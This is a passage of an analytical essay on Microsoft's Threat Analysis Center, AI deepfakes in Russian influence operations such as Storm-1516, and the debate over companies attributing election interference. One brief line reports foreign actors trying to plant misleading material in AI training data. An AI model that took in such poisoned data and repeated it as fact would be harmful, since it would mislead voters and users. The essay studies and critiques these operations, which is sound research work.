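MTAC's October comparison has a different weakness, which is that its two videos told different stories. One was a deepfake in which Harris seemed to joke crudely about attempts on Trump's life. It got tens of thousands of views on X, even after a correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT posted it. The other, the staged hit-and-run video, got millions of impressions. Microsoft took this as an illustration that traditional techniques had far more reach than AI, but the hit-and-run claim might have spread just as well with an AI-generated witness.

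### The surge of 2025

A year later MTAC's emphasis had changed. In its annual *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) wrote that AI use in influence operations had "picked up aggressively" over the previous six months. MTAC had seen AI copies of trusted news presenters, cloned voices, and attempts to plant misleading material in AI training data. It also described "AI-first" actors, who post huge amounts of synthetic material to wear audiences down instead of relying on one spectacular fake.

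Microsoft counted more than 200 pieces of AI-generated content from foreign adversaries in July 2025. Klepper (2025), writing for the Associated Press, called this more than double the number for July 2024, while Zhou (2025) called it more than four times as many. The two comparisons are compatible, and both writers also said the figure was over ten times the 2023 level.

The chart behind these numbers shows "assessed AI content samples" by posting date. The counts are probably monthly. A running total would be about 50 at most by July 2024, which doesn't fit with the hundreds of cases Watts said his team had logged by that September.

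Each sample is content that Microsoft judged to be made with AI and attributed to a government. The total can therefore rise because governments post more AI content, analysts search harder or detection improves. Better searching alone is unlikely to explain a rise this steep, but the true growth could be well below fourfold.

The count also doesn't measure how many people saw the material or believed it. According to Microsoft's guide to MTAC's work, its analysts care more about impact than output, and they judge impact by how many people the content reaches, how sensitive the subject and timing are, and how long it keeps circulating. MTAC estimates that about 5 percent of actors cause 95 percent of the impact. By that standard, 200 AI videos that nobody watches matter less than one staged interview that goes viral. So the surge doesn't contradict Watts, who accepted in 2024 that AI could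 produce more disinformation but doubted that it would be any good.

### The celebrity deepfakes of 2026

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Russian accounts used deepfakes on a larger scale. In early September, Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that a Russian bot network called Matryoshka posted them on X under the logos of real news outlets. In October, two senior Democrats in Congress said a classified US intelligence report had found that Moscow was using AI to undermine trust in candidates and in the elections.

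According to Meduza, Bloomberg found that fake engagement had inflated the posts' view counts, which reached tens or hundreds of thousands each. A clip might get 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. A video that people were really sharing would normally keep gaining views for a while and pick up some likes.

This fits Watts's view that fakes of very famous people don't work well. But it is a weak test of that, because if bots supplied most of the views, few voters had the chance to be fooled.

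Bloomberg's finding is also a reason to be careful with MTAC's 2024 figures, several of which were view counts from X. Nobody has shown that those counts were inflated, but the nearly 5 million views of the Walz video would be better evidence if Microsoft had said how many came from real people. The same is true for a video from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, which passed 1.3 million views in October 2026.

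### MTAC since October 2024

MTAC kept working after the October 2024 report, though that was still the latest entry on Microsoft's *Author* page for Watts in July 2026. MTAC supplied the AI findings in the 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, and in March 2026 its web page described its work, including tracking the malicious use of AI, in the present tense. The latest report listed on that page was also the October 2024 one.

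MTAC therefore seems to have moved at least some of its public work from its own reports to the *Digital Defense Report*, where the work is much less visible. That report is mostly about hacking and crime. The 2025 edition summarised MTAC's AI findings on one page, and Microsoft's post announcing it, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), discussed criminals first.

The table of contents of the 2026 edition (Microsoft, 2026) has no heading for influence operations, although the section on nation-state threats may cover some. According to a summary of the report, synthetic content makes people easier to manipulate and less confident in legitimate sources, but the summary doesn't mention elections. The edition covers July 2025 to June 2026, so it doesn't include the celebrity deepfakes, which came later.

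No Microsoft report on the 2026 midterms has come to light. Meduza credits researchers from Bot Blocker, Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University with exposing that autumn's videos. Microsoft may have warned campaigns or officials privately, as it did in 2024. That year, the public learned of the Iranian email about eight weeks after the hackers sent it.

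## Should a private company name those who interfere in elections?

### The case for company attribution

Companies have data that other investigators don't. Microsoft runs email and cloud services, which probably helped it spot the Iranian phishing email of June 2024. A social network has login records for its accounts. The Daily Signal's *Twitter Knew a Democrat Attack on Devin Nunes Was False* quotes Twitter's argument that researchers without the company's internal signals would find it "extraordinarily difficult" to tell whether a suspicious account was automated and Russian.

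That is a good argument for letting Twitter name Russian accounts, but a weaker one for letting Microsoft do so, since Microsoft is itself an outsider on X and Telegram. Microsoft's data gives it a much bigger advantage in attributing hacks than in attributing fake videos.

Companies can also publish faster than intelligence agencies. *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024) describes how, in October 2016, US intelligence agencies issued one statement about Russian interference and then said little until after the election. The agencies were much quicker in 2024, but Microsoft still published its findings on Iran ten days before they blamed the country.

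The third argument is that a company is independent of the government. An administration may not want to expose an operation that helps its own party, but a company can publish without the administration's permission.

### The American cuts

That last argument became more pressing in 2025, when the US government closed or shrank most of the offices that tracked foreign influence. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA placed on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda, accusing it of censoring Americans. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced she would dismantle ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core work elsewhere in her office.

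By the 2026 midterms, the public was hearing less directly from the government. CISA had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, but MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reported that it didn't respond when the Associated Press asked about new ones that October. The intelligence agencies did send Congress a classified assessment of foreign influence. Voters learned of it from two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, according to Matishak's *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (2026).

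So the agencies were still collecting intelligence, and the two lawmakers even described better access under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). But a Republican voter could easily dismiss a warning from Democrats about attacks on Democrats. The two also said the assessment showed Russia opposing candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). ODNI could have made that point with more authority.

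The cuts make company attribution more useful but also harder to trust. In 2024 readers could compare Microsoft's claims with statements from ODNI, the FBI and CISA. With fewer such statements, they have to rely more on the company's word. Microsoft is also not fully independent of the administration in office, because the government buys its software and regulates it. The company has no duty to publish, and if it withheld a finding to avoid a dispute, nobody outside the company would know.

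### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Christopher Paul, a social scientist at the research organisation RAND, said of *Defending Ukraine*, Microsoft's June 2022 report on the war, that "source citations are thin to nonexistent", according to SC Media's *Microsoft cyberwar report amid Russia-Ukraine conflict criticized*. He also complained that Microsoft credited many tables and figures to its own AI for Good Research Lab without saying enough about the lab's credentials. The report came out before MTAC existed in its present form, but the Charlie Hebdo attribution had a similar gap, because Microsoft withheld whatever tied the attack to one particular Iranian group.

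The usual reason given for withholding evidence is that publishing it would teach operators how to avoid being caught. That is a fair reason to withhold login records and similar data, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft sometimes leaves out its confidence level or a general description of the kind of private evidence it has.

Investigators can disclose a lot without ruining their methods, and doing so lets readers who disagree see where. In 2026 DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections*. Its analysts explained how they scored the similarity of posts on X and what score they counted as suspicious. They also warned that machine translation might have inflated some scores, and that journalists covering the same event would naturally use many of the same words.

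### Hamilton 68

Before he joined Microsoft, Watts was involved in a dispute over hidden evidence. He built the Hamilton 68 dashboard with J.M. Berger, Andrew Weisburd and Jonathon Morgan, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A View from the Digital Trenches*. The Alliance for Securing Democracy hosted it from August 2017 to December 2018. The dashboard tracked about 600 Twitter accounts and showed the hashtags, topics and links they tweeted most, but it didn't name the accounts.

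Watts and his collaborators drew the accounts from three networks. They built one around openly pro-Russian users and another around people who had spread disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The third consisted of bots that boosted similar messages. They picked accounts within each network mainly by how much those accounts interacted with the others. An American with no connection to Russia could therefore get onto the list by frequently retweeting accounts in one of the networks.

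The makers disclosed this in their 2017 methodology, which Berger wrote and which included users who "may or may not understand themselves" to be part of a pro-Russian network. Journalists often ignored the caveat and reported that Russian bots were pushing a hashtag. The makers tried again in early 2018 with the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, which explained that the dashboard did not "track bots" and that some of the accounts belonged to real users.

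Twitter staff were able to check the list because they could identify its accounts from the dashboard's requests for Twitter data. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published some of their internal emails in the Twitter Files' *MOVE OVER, JAYSON BLAIR*. The staff had concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Yoel Roth, who later ran Twitter's trust and safety team, wanted to tell the Alliance that Twitter would release the list if the Alliance didn't. His colleagues were wary of a fight, and Twitter never published its findings. Taibbi called the project a scam and wrote that, apart from a few RT accounts, the list was mostly ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons.

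The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied that it had always said the list included real people, and that it had often corrected reporters who misused the data. It said some of Taibbi's "ordinary" people had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media regularly retweeted. It defended the dashboard's findings on #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo about FBI surveillance, noting that accounts Twitter later tied to foreign operations had used the hashtag more than 5,000 times. But it also noted that it had said at the time that Russian-linked accounts made up a "very, very small percentage" of the activity. Taibbi called the reply "laughable and damning" in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*.

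"Scam" seems too strong for a project that published its method and its caveats, but the makers' defence has problems too. In 2017 they wrote that they had manually reviewed the final list and that it was at least 98 percent accurate. The Alliance later replied that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts". Both statements could be true if the team added accounts later, but then the 98 percent figure wouldn't cover the additions. And "accurate" meant only that an account was relevant to the network, whether or not Russia had anything to do with it.

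The dispute over Hamilton 68 doesn't show that any MTAC attribution is wrong. Hamilton 68 measured what a group of accounts was tweeting about, while MTAC usually tries to identify who made a particular video or website, and US agencies have supported some of its conclusions. The dispute does count against Watts's idea that investigators can recognise manipulators by their sustained, coordinated behaviour, because sincere people with strong opinions also post constantly and retweet each other. When MTAC has only public posts to go on, it also risks mistaking such people for agents.

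### Microsoft's business and its choice of targets

Expert critics of *Defending Ukraine* also worried that Microsoft stood to gain commercially by presenting itself as a defense against Russian cyberattacks, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. One critic, Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, wanted companies to publish such findings soberly and in the careful language of intelligence analysts.

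In Microsoft's defence, a commercial motive doesn't make a finding false, and an embarrassing mistake would be bad for business. Almost everyone else in the field also has something to gain. Rid has joked that people can make money in Washington, Brussels and Moscow by exaggerating the effects of disinformation, and perhaps the most in Washington.

I'd accept that defence for a well-documented attribution, but it works less well for claims about how big a threat is.

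Microsoft always has an interest in reporting larger numbers, and the evidence for them is often thin. For example, the Associated Press (2022) reported that Microsoft used AI tools to estimate its 2022 figures for the spread of Russian propaganda.

A related worry is that Microsoft may name America's rivals more readily than America's allies. Pamment and Smith's concern about market access is a version of this worry. All five of MTAC's 2024 election reports were about Russia, Iran and China.

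Microsoft could answer that US agencies named the same three countries. That answer is reasonable for an American election, but those agencies are unlikely to expose an operation by the United States or a close ally. Other American companies have exposed such operations. In November 2022 Meta linked a network of fake accounts it had removed to people associated with the US military. Meta had the advantage of finding the accounts on its own platforms, so Microsoft's silence about similar operations doesn't prove bias. Still, MTAC's reports are a poor guide to how much the United States and its allies interfere in other countries.

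### When exposure helps the propagandists

Rid's best-known objection applies to anyone who publicises influence operations. In 2024 he read leaked files from the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian contractors behind Doppelganger, which Microsoft calls Ruza Flood. The agency's staff were proud of being caught. One of their spreadsheets listed 163 press reports about their work, and a promotional video they made for Russia's Presidential Administration mentioned their exposure and the name Doppelganger in its first sentence.

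Rid told Jurecic and colleagues that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin, and that anxious Western coverage helped the agency get money. The files are good evidence that the agency used press coverage to sell its services. They don't show that the Kremlin would have cut its funding without the coverage, and Rid found the agency's claims of success too careless to rely on.

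He doesn't want researchers to keep quiet, because exposing too little also helps the adversary. He thinks exposure does the most good when it takes something away from the operators, such as their web domains. He also thinks the size of the audience should depend on how dangerous the operation is. Some operations are worth describing only to specialists, and a story should reach the front page only if the operation is a serious risk to somebody.

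By that standard, MTAC's detailed PDFs are easier to defend than its publicity. A contractor could have quoted Watts's October 2024 warning about election outcomes in a report to the Kremlin as evidence of its impact.

### Who corrects a mistake?

Roth stated the last objection most clearly in his emails about Hamilton 68. He thought real people had a right to know that someone had labelled them Russian stooges "without evidence or recourse". A government that Microsoft accuses can at least deny the accusation to the world's press, but a blogger or a small marketing firm can do little to respond.

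Governments rarely answer for mistaken attributions either, since much of their evidence is classified. A company also has competitors and academic critics who would like to prove it wrong, but they need the data to do it. In the Hamilton case, Twitter had the data but kept its objections private for about five years.

Common standards would help somewhat. In January 2026 EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group, published a framework for describing an operation by its behaviour, tools and tactics, so that investigators can tell whether they mean the same thing. The French agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign digital interference, developed the underlying model. The framework's endorsers include the European Union's diplomatic service, the German foreign ministry and DFRLab, but not Microsoft. The framework would make mistakes easier to spot, but even endorsers wouldn't have to correct them.

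### Who found Storm-1516?

Storm-1516 is a good test of these arguments because many organisations have investigated it. The operation typically makes a video in which a supposed witness accuses a politician of something scandalous. It then passes the story through obscure websites and paid influencers until the source is hard to trace.

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University identified the campaign first. One of their leads was an October 2023 story on a Nigerian news site claiming that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. They spent months tracing such stories, according to Clemson News' *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*. That December, *Infektion’s Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) compared the campaign to a notorious Soviet one and described how it hid the origin of its claims.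 Around the same time, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found a fake Washington news site called DCWeekly during a routine scan. The site belonged to a network run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia.

MTAC named the operation later, according to Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025). The name helped researchers in several countries recognize that they were describing the same operation, and most of them adopted it. Microsoft also judged that the operation was probably an offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's old troll farm. But Clemson had already discovered the operation without Microsoft's private data.

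MTAC may still be counting the operation's videos. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026) reports that MTAC recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos in the first quarter of 2026. That figure is hard to reconcile with a Bloomberg investigation that found just over 190 separate stories since August 2023, unless MTAC counted many versions of each. The article may have confused the two sources, because it describes MTAC's videos with almost the same percentages that Bloomberg gave for its stories.

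### France and the evidence on Russian military intelligence

In May 2025 VIGINUM published an analysis of 77 Storm-1516 operations up to 5 March that year. It confirmed from open sources that Dougan and people from Prigozhin's circle were involved. It also found that the operators had probably recruited people to act or record voices for more than half of the operations, according to Facta.

The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) went further in one sentence, calling Storm-1516 a group "created by Russia". Elsewhere in the statement, the ministry wrote only that the group was "reportedly linked" to people in Russia, some of them close to the government. The second wording is closer to what VIGINUM had found.

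The claim that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, is behind Storm-1516 rests mostly on secret sources. In October 2024 the Washington Post described more than 150 pages of documents from a European intelligence service. The documents named Yury Khoroshenky, allegedly an officer in the GRU's Unit 29155, as the person who had financed and coordinated the operation. VIGINUM found close links between Khoroshenky and people around the operation but couldn't confirm that he or his unit directed it.

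Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* summarises an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation in which Ukrainian intelligence says that Unit 29155 paid for the operation's servers and AI tools and that Khoroshenky coordinates it. This could be independent confirmation or the same intelligence reaching a second news outlet, since the Post did not name its European service and the basis of Ukraine's claim is not public. Ukraine also has an obvious interest in blaming the GRU.

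Microsoft's theory about the troll farm is compatible with the GRU claim, because former Prigozhin employees could be working with GRU money. The US Treasury has sanctioned another body, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in 2024. VIGINUM thought this might mean that the center produces Storm-1516's content. Later evidence has strongly supported the judgement that the operation is Russian, but it is much less certain who gives the orders.

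### The videos of October 2026

Two weeks before the midterms, a month-old X account with few followers posted two fake videos accusing a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. According to NPR, 15 accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. It had roughly 857,000 views within a day.

NPR credits Clemson, Graphika and Alethea with the analysis and doesn't mention Microsoft. This suggests that the public can learn about such an operation quickly without MTAC, but it is hardly an argument against company attribution, since Graphika and Alethea are private companies. NPR's story named neither the candidate nor the accusation, which is close to what Rid advises.

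Five days later the Associated Press described videos attacking Sherrod Brown in Ohio and James Talarico in Texas. The Brown video used pictures of his former staff, including Haya Akbik, a former intern, who said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". Linvill thought Storm-1516 had probably made the videos. MPR News reported that they resembled its earlier work and that the accounts that shared them had shared its material before.

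Those reasons are sensible, but they depend on earlier attributions being right, and they are weaker if the accounts work for money. In 2024 an X user admitted taking $100 from a pro-Kremlin influencer to post a Storm-1516 video. A commercial network had promoted the operation's stories in Hungary, and DFRLab found that at least seven of the network's accounts also spread the operation's stories about Armenia. An account that posts for whoever pays could later spread another client's fake, and an analyst who relied on the account's history would blame Storm-1516.

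DFRLab's study of websites offers stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on who shared what. Ten of the twelve sites it compared in one group had several technical features in common. Two shared a registered author and had nearly identical page structures, and three had published fluent Armenian articles with stray Russian words. DFRLab concluded that the ten sites probably had a common origin, but cautioned that the technical evidence alone didn't tie them to Storm-1516 or any named operator.
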